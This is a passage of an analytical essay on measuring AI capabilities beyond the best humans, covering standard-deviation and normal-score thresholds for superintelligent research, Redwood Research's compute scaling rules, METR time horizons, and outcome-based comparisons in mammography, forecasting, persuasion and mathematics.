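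Switching from the value of work to normal scores also changed what the rule requires if value has a heavy tail. Suppose the best of 1,000 researchers is 3.7 times as valuable as the median. Under the April 2025 rule, a superintelligent researcher has to be about 14 times as valuable as the best human. Under the December rule, it has to be as rare as one person in 10^22. That person would also be about 14 times as valuable as the best researcher if value is lognormal, but more than 4,000 times as valuable if value follows a power law with the same ratio of best to median. Normal scores don't depend on how anyone measures value, so two fields with the same threshold in SDs can require very different amounts of improvement.

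### Sampling past the limits of biology

Unlimited sampling works as a thought experiment only if the human distribution has no upper limit. Sprinting probably has one, which Einmahl and He cautiously estimate at 9.49 seconds for the men's 100 metres. If they are right, a robot that ran the distance in 9.48 seconds would beat every human runner that unlimited sampling could produce. It would be only 1% faster than Usain Bolt, but its percentile would be 100, its normal score would be infinite, and it would pass the twice-the-gap test for sprinting.

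Something similar could happen with intellectual work. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tentatively puts the limit of human variation at about 7 to 9 SDs above the median of a profession, at least without aggressive genetic engineering. The 7.5 SDs for a group of 100 are within that range, but 9.7 and 15 are above it. Under a literal reading of the sampling rule, a small improvement would then take an AI's score from 8 or 9 to infinity, and thresholds of 9.7 and 15 would be equivalent.

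To get around this, Redwood Research suggests extending whatever underlying quantity makes people differ, instead of counting people. As a toy example, suppose ability is the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. The mean is 50 and the SD is 5, so someone with 100 heads is 10 SDs above average. About one person in 10^30 would get that result, which converts to a normal score of 11.5. An AI with the equivalent of 105 heads is 11 SDs above average if we count heads, but its score is infinite if we count people.

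Counting heads gives sensible distances past the human limit, but it requires knowing what the heads are, and nobody knows that for research ability. The distances also depend on the choice of scale, a problem normal scores were meant to avoid, because squaring the number of heads would change every distance. Kokotajlo and colleagues' definition counts people, so it needs only a ranking of people, but it cannot distinguish between AIs past the limit of human variation. In practice, forecasters who speak of an AI 10 or 15 SDs above the median are extrapolating an unknown quantity, regardless of their stated definition.

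### What one SD of research taste is worth

Forecasters also need to convert SDs into effects. Kokotajlo and colleagues do this mainly through research taste, their name for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. They measure it by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Taste matters in their model because AI companies have limited computing power for experiments. Once AI has automated the coding, further progress depends heavily on running the right experiments.

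The model treats human research taste as lognormal, so each extra SD multiplies it by the same factor. In the December 2025 version, Lifland's central estimate was that the best researcher gets 3.7 times as much value per experiment as the median one. The model places that researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, so each SD multiplies the value per experiment by about 1.5.

The SDs then cancel out of the threshold. An AI that is three times as many SDs above the median as the best human has about 51 (3.7³) times the median researcher's taste and about 14 (3.7²) times the best researcher's. These figures are the same whether the best researcher is 2.5 or 5 SDs above the median, as long as that person has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. "Fourteen times the value per experiment" is easier to picture than "9.7 SDs", and someone could in principle test it.

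The rule squares the ratio of best to median, so that ratio matters a great deal. The first estimates came from a survey of eight current or former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and they attributed a factor of 3.25 to better choice of experiments. In August 2026 Lifland raised his estimate of the taste ratio from 3.7 to 4, Kokotajlo kept his at 4, and Halstead gave 4.35.

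| Best researcher's taste, relative to the median | AI's taste at the threshold, relative to the best researcher |
|---|---|
| 3.25 | 11 |
| 3.7 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 4.35 | 19 |

The estimates are fairly close together, but they are not independent. The same few people made most of them, partly from the same surveys.

#### Is every SD worth the same?

A later survey of 12 people provides a check on the constant factor. The forecasters compared the value of an SD between the 90th percentile and the top with its average value between the median and the top. A ratio of 1 means an SD is worth as much near the top as on average. The median ratio was 1.01 when the top was defined as the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 when it was defined as the best of 100.

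This is some evidence for a lognormal distribution within the human range. If the ratios compare logarithms, as the model's formula suggests, a power law with the same best and median researchers would give about 1.3. But the two stretches overlap because both end at the top researcher, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The answers are also guesses about colleagues, not measurements of their experiments, and one of the forecasters advised treating them with great caution.

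The larger problem is that the survey stops at the best human, about 3 SDs above the median, while the model continues to 9 or more. The AI researcher Thomas Kwa, who reviewed the model after talking to its developers, wrote that he had no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the median could find 50 times better research ideas. One of the developers replied that the model also includes an upper limit on taste, so growth is slower than exponential far from the human range. The limit makes the curve more realistic, but it is also a guess. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the best possible choice of experiments was at least 1,000 times better than the best human's. At a factor of 1.5 per SD, that limit would be about 16 SDs above the best researcher, so it would have little effect on the first 6 SDs above that researcher.

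There are arguments for both larger and smaller returns past the best human. An AI that is better than everyone before it may find many ideas that are easy for it but that no person could have had, just as the first competent researcher in a new field finds the easy results still there. But some kinds of improvement have a limit. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes a hypothetical laboratory that can run ten large experiments, from which a superstar would get three insights and a merely very good researcher two. Even a perfect researcher could succeed in only ten of the ten, which is 3.3 times the superstar's rate. To be worth 14 times as much per experiment, an AI would also have to choose experiments whose successes matter much more.

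Epoch AI also argues that large pay gaps, which Kokotajlo and Lifland cite as evidence of large differences among researchers, can arise between researchers of nearly equal quality. Superstar AI researchers do earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but a small improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users, and a laboratory short of computing power can't replace one excellent researcher with several good ones. Epoch AI knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality, and notes that it may have several dimensions, such as inventing algorithms and coordinating large clusters of computers. If so, a researcher could rank at the top on one dimension and in the middle on another, and who counted as "the best researcher" would depend on how the forecaster combined them.

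Researchers have begun to measure taste directly. Lifland and colleagues report preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Such measurements can show how fast AI crosses the human range, but a score equal to the experts' doesn't show how valuable the tenth SD of taste is.

#### Where the SD does its work

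The model uses SDs to estimate how quickly research taste will improve, even though the threshold can be stated without them. There was little direct data on AI's taste, so the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures and assumed that taste would improve at a similar pace. This requires a unit that applies across fields, because a gain of 200 chess points can't be compared with a gain of ten exam marks until both are converted into normal scores.

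The forecast depends heavily on this borrowed rate. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland called the rate at which AI taste improves by far the most important parameter for the speed of progress after AI has automated coding. Kokotajlo's central estimate was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Using 2.1 instead of 3.0 in Kokotajlo's version lengthened the time from automated coding to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. In August 2026 Lifland raised his estimate to 2.3, and Halstead's was 2.69.

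The same parameter helps determine whether AI progress would speed up through better taste alone, without more computing power or better coding. At Lifland's central estimates in December 2025, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations successive doublings got faster. A forecast can therefore show either steady progress or an explosion, depending on how many human SDs AI is assumed to gain and how much difference each one makes.

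### Redwood Research's two rules

Redwood Research starts from computing power. Its unit is effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain. The post asks what a tenfold increase would buy once AI systems match the best humans, and answers that a developer might get three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and also more capable. It measures the gain in capability by one of two rules:

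- The rank rule says that the AI's rank among human professionals improves 20-fold. Moving from 1,000th best to 50th best is one such improvement. Past first place, a 20-fold improvement is like choosing the best person from 20 Earths.
- The SD rule says that the AI gains about 1.2 SDs within the profession, which Redwood Research assumes is normally distributed.

The rules agree at skill levels that are good but not exceptional. An AI 1.5 SDs above the median is at about the 93rd percentile, and a gain of 1.2 SDs takes it past 19 in 20 of the people still ahead of it. At higher levels, the same gain overtakes a larger share of the people still ahead, because the normal curve thins out increasingly fast.

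| Starting point | Improvement in rank from 1.2 more SDs |
|---|---|
| 1 SD above the median | 11-fold |
| 1.5 SDs | 19-fold |
| 2 SDs | 33-fold |
| 3 SDs | 100-fold |
| 5 SDs (about the best of 2 million people) | 1,000-fold |
| 10 SDs | 370,000-fold |

The difference comes from the shape of the tail. Under the rank rule, the share of people better than the AI shrinks by a constant factor with each step, as in an exponential distribution. Under the SD rule, the logarithm of that share falls with the square of the distance.

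Redwood Research applies both rules to six tenfold increases, its median guess for the first year after AI fully automates AI research. In a field of two million people, an AI that starts as 100th best would match about the best person from a million Earths under the rank rule. Under the SD rule, it would rise from 4 SDs above the median to about 11, a level so rare that finding one such person would require more than 10^21 Earths. The twice-the-gap rule requires 15 SDs in a field of this size, which the same AI would reach after about 9 tenfold increases under the SD rule and about 35 under the rank rule. Forecasters who agreed on the AI's progress up to the 93rd percentile could therefore disagree about whether superintelligence was within reach.

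Redwood Research prefers SDs overall, but expects them to overstate progress near the top of the human range, where AI has historically moved more slowly, and thinks rank may work better there. Its main argument against using rank beyond that range comes from Go. It considers the best Go program that developers could now build with 10^25 computing operations, which might be 3 to 8 tenfold increases beyond the point where programs first beat the best human. By the rank rule, this program would equal the best player from between 8,000 and 26 billion Earths. Redwood Research expects it to beat the best player from a billion Earths easily, and suspects that no number of Earths would produce its equal. That guess is reasonable for a game in which programs are already far ahead, but it undermines the literal meaning of the SD rule, because a player whom no number of Earths could match has no finite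 score on a normal distribution.

#### Where 1.2 SDs comes from

The estimate is based on several comparisons between AI models and human test-takers. Redwood Research converted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's percentiles on standard exams into normal scores and subtracted one from the other.

| Exam | GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and maths | 0.5 SDs |
| GRE quantitative (graduate admissions) | 1.0 |
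| LSAT (law school admissions) | 1.2 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus | 1.9 |

The average gain is 1.2 SDs. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so the gain per tenfold increase is 0.8 to 1.2 SDs. But the gains differ almost fourfold between exams, even though all the exams test knowledge and reasoning that schools teach. This is a reason for caution about applying a pace in SDs from one skill to another, as the AI Futures model does with research taste. GPT-4 also cost about 20 times as much per token at release, so the exams don't test the claim that developers would get more copies and higher speed as well.

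The second comparison uses OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and AIME, an American mathematics competition, each model was about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computing power as o1, and Redwood Research thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar. These results favour SDs over rank, because the gains in SDs stayed about the same, whereas under the rank rule they should have shrunk as the models improved.

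Two further comparisons give much higher figures. In one run of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, the rating rose from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best while training time less than tripled. That suggests about 4 SDs per tenfold increase, although other Go programs crossed this range more slowly. The second comparison is with human brain size. People whose brains are 1 SD larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in volume would take 20 such steps, which gives 6 SDs of IQ. Redwood Research gives this figure little weight because it extends a weak correlation among brains of fairly similar size to a brain ten times the normal volume. It describes its own estimate as a bit above 1 SD, with "huge error bars".

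The post cross-checks its estimate with a gap multiple. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. If fully automated research then delivers five years' worth of progress in one year, AI will improve by 2.5 such gaps. Redwood Research puts the median employee at 1.5 SDs in the wider field and the best few at 4.5, so each gap is 3 SDs and 2.5 gaps are 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from six tenfold increases. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, this system would qualify as a superintelligent researcher.

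That result is fragile because AI would already have been speeding up research while it crossed the gap. In one of Redwood Research's examples, AI crosses the gap in one year with research moving at three times the normal pace, so the gap equals three years of ordinary progress. Five years of ordinary progress then covers only 1.7 gaps, and the system falls short of the threshold.

Redwood Research calls the post more speculative and confusing than its usual work. It warns that when AI matches experts at a job overall, it may already be radically superhuman at some parts of it, so a single number of SDs will describe it badly. It also expects some fields to have steep diminishing returns, where being 6 SDs better than the best human makes little practical difference. The best available way to judge whether a field is like this is to check whether its best professionals achieve much more than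 its good ones. In AI research they seem to, but returns could still fall off just past the best human, and comparing people wouldn't reveal it.

### Whose standard deviation?

The two groups' estimates can be combined because they share a unit. Six tenfold increases at 1.2 SDs each add up to 7.2 SDs. If each SD multiplies research taste by 1.5, that would make an AI's research taste about 20 times better. Someone who doubts the result can dispute the gain per tenfold increase or the value of each SD, which they couldn't do with a phrase like "vastly superhuman".

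The combination assumes that an SD is the same size throughout. The exam figures use SDs among people who sat the exams, Redwood Research applies them to a profession, and the AI Futures Project's factor is for researchers at one company. Each group is more selected than the one before. Redwood Research acknowledges the mixture of groups but doubts that this changes its conclusions much.

How much the choice of reference population matters depends on the unit. Suppose a profession consists of everyone in the top 10% on some ability that is normally distributed in the population. The SD within the profession is only 0.41 times the population's, so an AI that gains 1.2 population SDs gains 2.9 of the profession's SDs, a difference large enough that it would make the calculation unusable. In normal scores, the same improvement is a gain of 2.0 for an AI that starts at the profession's median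 and 1.3 for one that starts near the best of two million people. Far above the median, restricting the population to its top 10% makes each ability level ten times less rare, which hardly changes its normal score. Normal scores are therefore a better unit than raw SDs for this purpose, and Redwood Research's confidence is reasonable for systems near the top.

The advantage depends on knowing the AI's percentile. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, the percentile is looked up from the AI's capability, but no such table exists beyond the best human, and the project's model doesn't use one. It adds SDs at an assumed rate as effective compute grows, then converts them into taste with an assumed factor. Relabelling the scale never changes a percentile, but both of these assumptions are claims about particular intervals on the scale. If each SD multiplied taste by 1.5 up to the best human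 researcher but only by 1.2 beyond, an AI 6.5 SDs above that person would have about 3 times their taste instead of 14 times, and its score in SDs would be the same.

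## Task times and outcomes: measuring systems past the expert ceiling

Forecasters have to guess how much difference an SD makes beyond the best human because almost nobody has measured systems that capable. Measuring them is hard partly because, for most tasks, experts decide which answers are right. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this works only while the experts are better than the system they are marking.

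### When experts write the answer key

Manheim's example is chess in 1970. Programs such as Mac Hack VI won some tournaments but were much weaker than grandmasters, so developers could have measured progress by having grandmasters grade each move. This would have ranked programs well for decades but stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won.

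A system's score can even fall as the system improves. Suppose the answer key for a set of scans consists of radiologists' labels, cancer or no cancer, which are right 90% of the time. A system that imitates the radiologists perfectly scores 100%, though it too is right only 90% of the time. If it then learns to correct all their mistakes, its score drops to 90%, so this key ranks the better system below the worse one. The faulty answer keys in the section on tests only hid part of a system's lead.

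Competition and later outcomes can measure a system whose answers experts can't judge. In chess, the result of the game replaces the grandmaster's opinion. If a system reports cancer on a scan that looks clear to every doctor, someone can check a year later whether the patient has a tumour that doctors can see. Manheim doubts that anyone would check. He thinks treatment advice would be even harder to evaluate, because doctors would reject advice that looked wrong to them, and nobody would find out whether it would have worked.

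Outcomes can also have ceilings. Manheim notes that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. But they keep to the speed limit, so their accident rate can't show whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

### Human time as a ruler

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human professional needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Models are usually several times faster than people, so the horizon is not how long the model itself works. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the results.

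To find the human times, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They report that people typically made about four attempts at each task, and that 29% of the task lengths are experts' estimates because METR had no usable human times.

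For each model, METR fits the curve

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time. The model succeeds half the time when the log-odds are zero, so its horizon h satisfies log₂(h) = α/β. This closely resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty.

If β is 0.69, each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. The next table applies this to a model with a horizon of four hours and compares it with an alternative curve, in which the chance of success halves with every four hours of human time.

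| Human time | Chance of success, METR's curve | Chance of success, exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits both kinds of curve to mathematical programming problems. The two kinds rank the models almost identically and give horizons of the same order of magnitude. But as the table shows, two curves with the same horizon can differ widely on long tasks.

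The published horizons have risen quickly, and so has their uncertainty.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the models could do nearly all of the tasks. METR (2026) had already noted in January that few tasks remained that the latest models could not do, and in May it labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

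In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a report on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which adds that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. However, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks as ones "estimated" to take people far longer. Timing several professionals for weeks on each task would be very expensive. The top of the scale therefore depends on expert judgement again, because a person has to estimate how long a task takes even when a program can check the model's answer.

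#### Whose time?

The measured length of a task depends on who is timed. In a post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) notes that top engineers would be faster than the professionals it hires. On maintenance tasks from METR's own codebase, its engineers were about ten times faster than the contractors, mostly because they already knew the code. A task that takes the contractors ten hours would therefore take the engineers about one.

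METR's figures also give a rough idea of how much human times vary. Using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the figures by about 25%. If the times for a task are lognormal, that difference implies an SD of about 0.7 in the natural logarithm of time, or somewhat more because each task has so few attempts. Someone 1 SD faster than average would then take about half as long. Some of that spread is luck on the day, so the SD of people's underlying speed is smaller.

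This SD measures how fast people finish a task, while a horizon measures which tasks a model can do, so the SD can't be used to convert a horizon into human SDs. METR could place people on the same scale as models by treating them as test-takers. The contractors' horizon is only about 1.5 hours, because many of their attempts at longer tasks failed. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is more than 25 times as long, but that ratio depends heavily on the conditions in which the contractors worked and doesn't mean the model is 25 times as good an engineer.

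### Twice the horizon, twice the capability?

Few people who have used both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would accept that the step between them was a greater advance than everything from the first computer program to Opus 4.5. Yet that would follow if capability were proportional to the time horizon. METR's revised figures give Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, a horizon of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, and proportionality would make Opus 4.6 about two and a half times as capable.

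On a log scale the step is ordinary, at 1.3 doublings. Going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.5's 293 minutes took 6.2. Across METR's results, each doubling goes with an increase of about six percentage points in the share of tasks completed, so 1.3 doublings correspond to roughly eight points.

One explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. A problem a little beyond someone's skill can take them ten times as long as one a little within it, and a slightly harder one can take a hundred times as long. If so, when an AI improves at a steady pace, its horizon will grow exponentially, and that exponential growth reflects how people slow down on hard tasks as much as how fast AI is improving.

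Nguyen and Fithian tested part of this by estimating each task's difficulty for AI from the models' successes and failures, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It does over most of the range, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. They also see no reason why the relationship should stay linear for tasks longer than those in the data, which go up to about 30 hours.

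They also found that the models' Rasch abilities, suitably rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published horizons on a log scale, with an R² of 0.996, which further supports using the log scale. The log horizon can therefore serve as an ability score whose unit is a fixed change in the odds of completing METR's tasks. It is as good an interval scale as other Rasch scales, with the same open choice between odds and log-odds.

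One argument for reading the horizon in hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. METR doesn't endorse that reading, because when an AI fails at a longer task, it can take a person longer to find and fix the problem. In its January post, METR treats the trend as the main result and gives little weight to any one model's horizon. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap between 5.3 and 20.4 hours, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the overlap suggests, because models tend to fail on the same tasks.

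### Tasks nobody can finish

A horizon of a week means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a professional a week. A task that no professional can finish has no human completion time, so it can't be placed on the curve.

It is hard to estimate how long a person would need for a problem that no person has solved. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half without success. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models. Before that, mathematicians' failures gave only a lower limit on the time a person would need. A proof might have taken another 20 years or another 2,000, or no individual might ever have managed it. Adding up the years everyone spent on it would not help, because METR counts a task as long only if people cannot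 easily divide it among themselves.

METR has the same difficulty with ordinary failures. When someone gives up after eight hours, it suggests that the task takes longer than that, but METR leaves such attempts out because people often fail for irrelevant reasons. Including them would increase the estimated task times. If every attempt at a task failed, the estimate would depend entirely on the distribution the statistician assumed for human completion times.

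A system has an infinite time horizon if it can do more than half of the tasks at every length people can manage. METR considers this a good argument for expecting artificial general intelligence to have an infinite horizon. A system slightly better than the best human and one vastly better could both have infinite horizons. Time horizons are therefore a sensible unit for systems crossing the human range, but they can't measure how far a system exceeds it.

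An alternative is to measure reliability on tasks of a fixed length, but this requires much better tests. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range. If 2% of those tasks were broken, every model would score at most 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### Cancers found and missed

The Swedish mammography trial included the follow-up that Manheim thought unlikely. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to the usual reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which software rated the risk of each scan and radiologists made the decisions. They then counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings.

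Screening with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, a difference that could be due to chance. In interim results, the AI-supported radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

The share of cancers missed fell from 26.2% to 19.5%, a reduction of about a quarter, but the number that surfaced later fell by only 12%. Both figures can be right only if AI-supported screening found about 29% more cancers. Random assignment should make the groups equally ill, so most of the extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have surfaced after the follow-up ended, or never. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment, and both raise the percentage detected.

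The trial yields a ratio of cancers missed or found, which is meaningful without reference to human spread. It doesn't yield an SD or a gap multiple, because it compares two ways of organising a clinic. Calculating those would require detection rates for individual radiologists and for the software working alone. The trial is also limited in what it can show about the software, because the AI-supported group got no credit at screening for any correct warning the radiologists dismissed.

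### Forecasts that events settle

Forecasts can be scored without an answer key, by comparing them with what happens. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run a series of contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the latest contest by 0.26 points per question.

The score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the professionals and the bots gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points, which means they typically gave the true outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%.

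That gap is well within the noise. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the bots could really be anywhere from 6 points ahead to 6 behind. Establishing a lead of even one point would take about 40 times as many questions. Scoring forecasts against actual events is impartial but slow, particularly when both sides are good and the differences between them are small.

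The maximum score also depends on the human forecasts. If professionals give the true outcome an 80% chance, a perfect forecaster can beat them by only 22 points on that question. A large lead is possible only on questions where the professionals are very uncertain or wrong.

Whether AI has matched the best human depends on which entrants are compared. The bot team and the professional team were level, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots for the team mattered even more. A team of all 274 bots would have lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, so adding weaker copies to a team can cancel out the advantage of having more members.

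### Persuasion against champions

In persuasion, the person being persuaded decides the outcome. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader and rated the policy again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics instead.

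The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as they could. They held a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and selected about the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

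| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, in the first study | 12.9 |

These points are percentage points of agreement, a unit that doesn't depend on how much persuaders differ. But the data also allow the AI's advantage to be measured in units of human spread. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 318 persuaders, and none exceeded the AI's. They predict that 0.09% of new tournament winners would beat the AI, the highest share for any class of persuader. If winners' effects are normally distributed, the AI is 3.1 SDs above the average winner. Few other studies have measured enough individuals on a real outcome to calculate such a figure, though it still depends on the assumed shape of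 the distribution beyond the best persuader measured.

If we count random laypeople as the median and elite debaters as the best, the AI's gap multiple is 4.6/3.6, or 1.3. If we instead count the coached debaters as the best and use the AI's result from the same study, the multiple is about 0.8. Eight hours of coaching was enough to lower the multiple from above 1 to below 1, even though the improvement in the debaters' scores was not statistically significant.

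Agreement is only a stated opinion, so the last of the studies measured donations. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. This output ratio is consistent with the AI's smaller lead on the attitude scale, since a modest difference in how convinced people are can decide whether they give at all.

#### Skill or speed?

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

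The AI's advantage in this setting therefore came from how much it could write in the time available. Its conversations were also longer, at 6.4 turns against the debaters' 4.7, so the tie may overstate the quality of its individual messages. The distinction between quantity and quality hardly matters to a campaign manager, because real chatbots do write quickly, but it is very important for judging whether the AI has found arguments that no human would think of.

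### Ratios to human output

Solved problems are harder to compare with a single person's work. Djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. Fewer were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, with at most four in any single year.

At an annual rate of 64, mathematics was moving 16 times as fast as in its best earlier year and at least 70 times as fast as in an average one. If we treat years as the individuals, the gap multiple is between 15 and 20 on the raw scale and at most 1.9 on the log scale, so whether the result passes the forecasters' threshold of 2 again depends on the scale. Either speed ratio shows the break with all earlier years more clearly than the gap multiples do.

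The ratio compares AI systems, and mathematicians working with them, with the whole profession in earlier years. Output of this kind is roughly the product of three things:

- the quality of each attempt
- the number of attempts a copy makes per year
- the number of copies

Suppose a person has a 10% chance of solving a problem and time for one attempt. An AI with a 0.1% chance per attempt can make 3,000 independent attempts, which gives it a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once. The AI is more than nine times as likely to succeed, even though its chance per attempt is a hundred times lower. Making many attempts works for proofs because someone can recognise the correct one among thousands of failures, but it would not work for choosing a research direction, where nobody can tell which of 3,000 suggestions is the good one.

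Measured output also depends on whether one counts papers or problems. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in October, so counting papers nearly doubles the output. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers and revised 14 within a day, about 2% of the total, but Grossman points out that the assessment had only begun. A specialist once told her that perhaps 20 or 30 people in the world could understand her work. Checking a proof is easier than finding it, but the number of people who can check is limited, and so is their ability to say which results matter.

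In software security, for example, the ratio shrinks as the standard rises. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people were reporting vulnerabilities much faster than before, but the increase was generally smaller for more severe ones. Databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited grew significantly more slowly than databases of all known vulnerabilities. Reporting only the total will therefore overstate the gain in what most people care about.

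A fixed list of problems also has a ceiling. Only 68 of djbinder's top 100 remain unsolved, so the recent rate of solving them could last about a year at most, however capable the systems become.

### Far ahead on some tasks, behind on others

All of these outcomes concern one activity. Averaging across activities creates a further problem when a system's strengths differ from ours. Suppose a person needs an hour for each of two tasks, and an AI does one 100 times as fast as the person and the other at a tenth of the person's speed.

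| Way of averaging | AI's speed relative to a person |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the two ratios | 50 times as fast |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 times as fast |
| Total time for both tasks | One-fifth as fast |

The last row is right for a job that requires both tasks, because the AI needs ten hours for the second one. Doubling its speed on the first task would raise the arithmetic mean to 100 but save only 18 seconds. The first row is misleading for that job, but it is reasonable for someone who can choose to give the AI only the first kind of task.

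Differences this large occur in practice. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. The November update added tasks that call for judgement, which a system can fail even if it can complete a week's programming. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

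Even a horizon within one field is an average. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate mostly reflects that it can do some tasks and not others. A tenfold increase in the horizon would not show which of the previously failed tasks had become possible.

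Reporting scores by subject partly solves this problem. On the Epoch index, for example, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, six points higher than in software engineering. Averaging human SDs would be worse than averaging index points, because fields where people barely differ, such as common sense, would dominate the average.

### What an evaluator should report

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, the human results with which researchers compare AI. They argue that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable claims of superhuman performance, and they offer a checklist for future studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, similarly requires researchers to report the number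 of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's.

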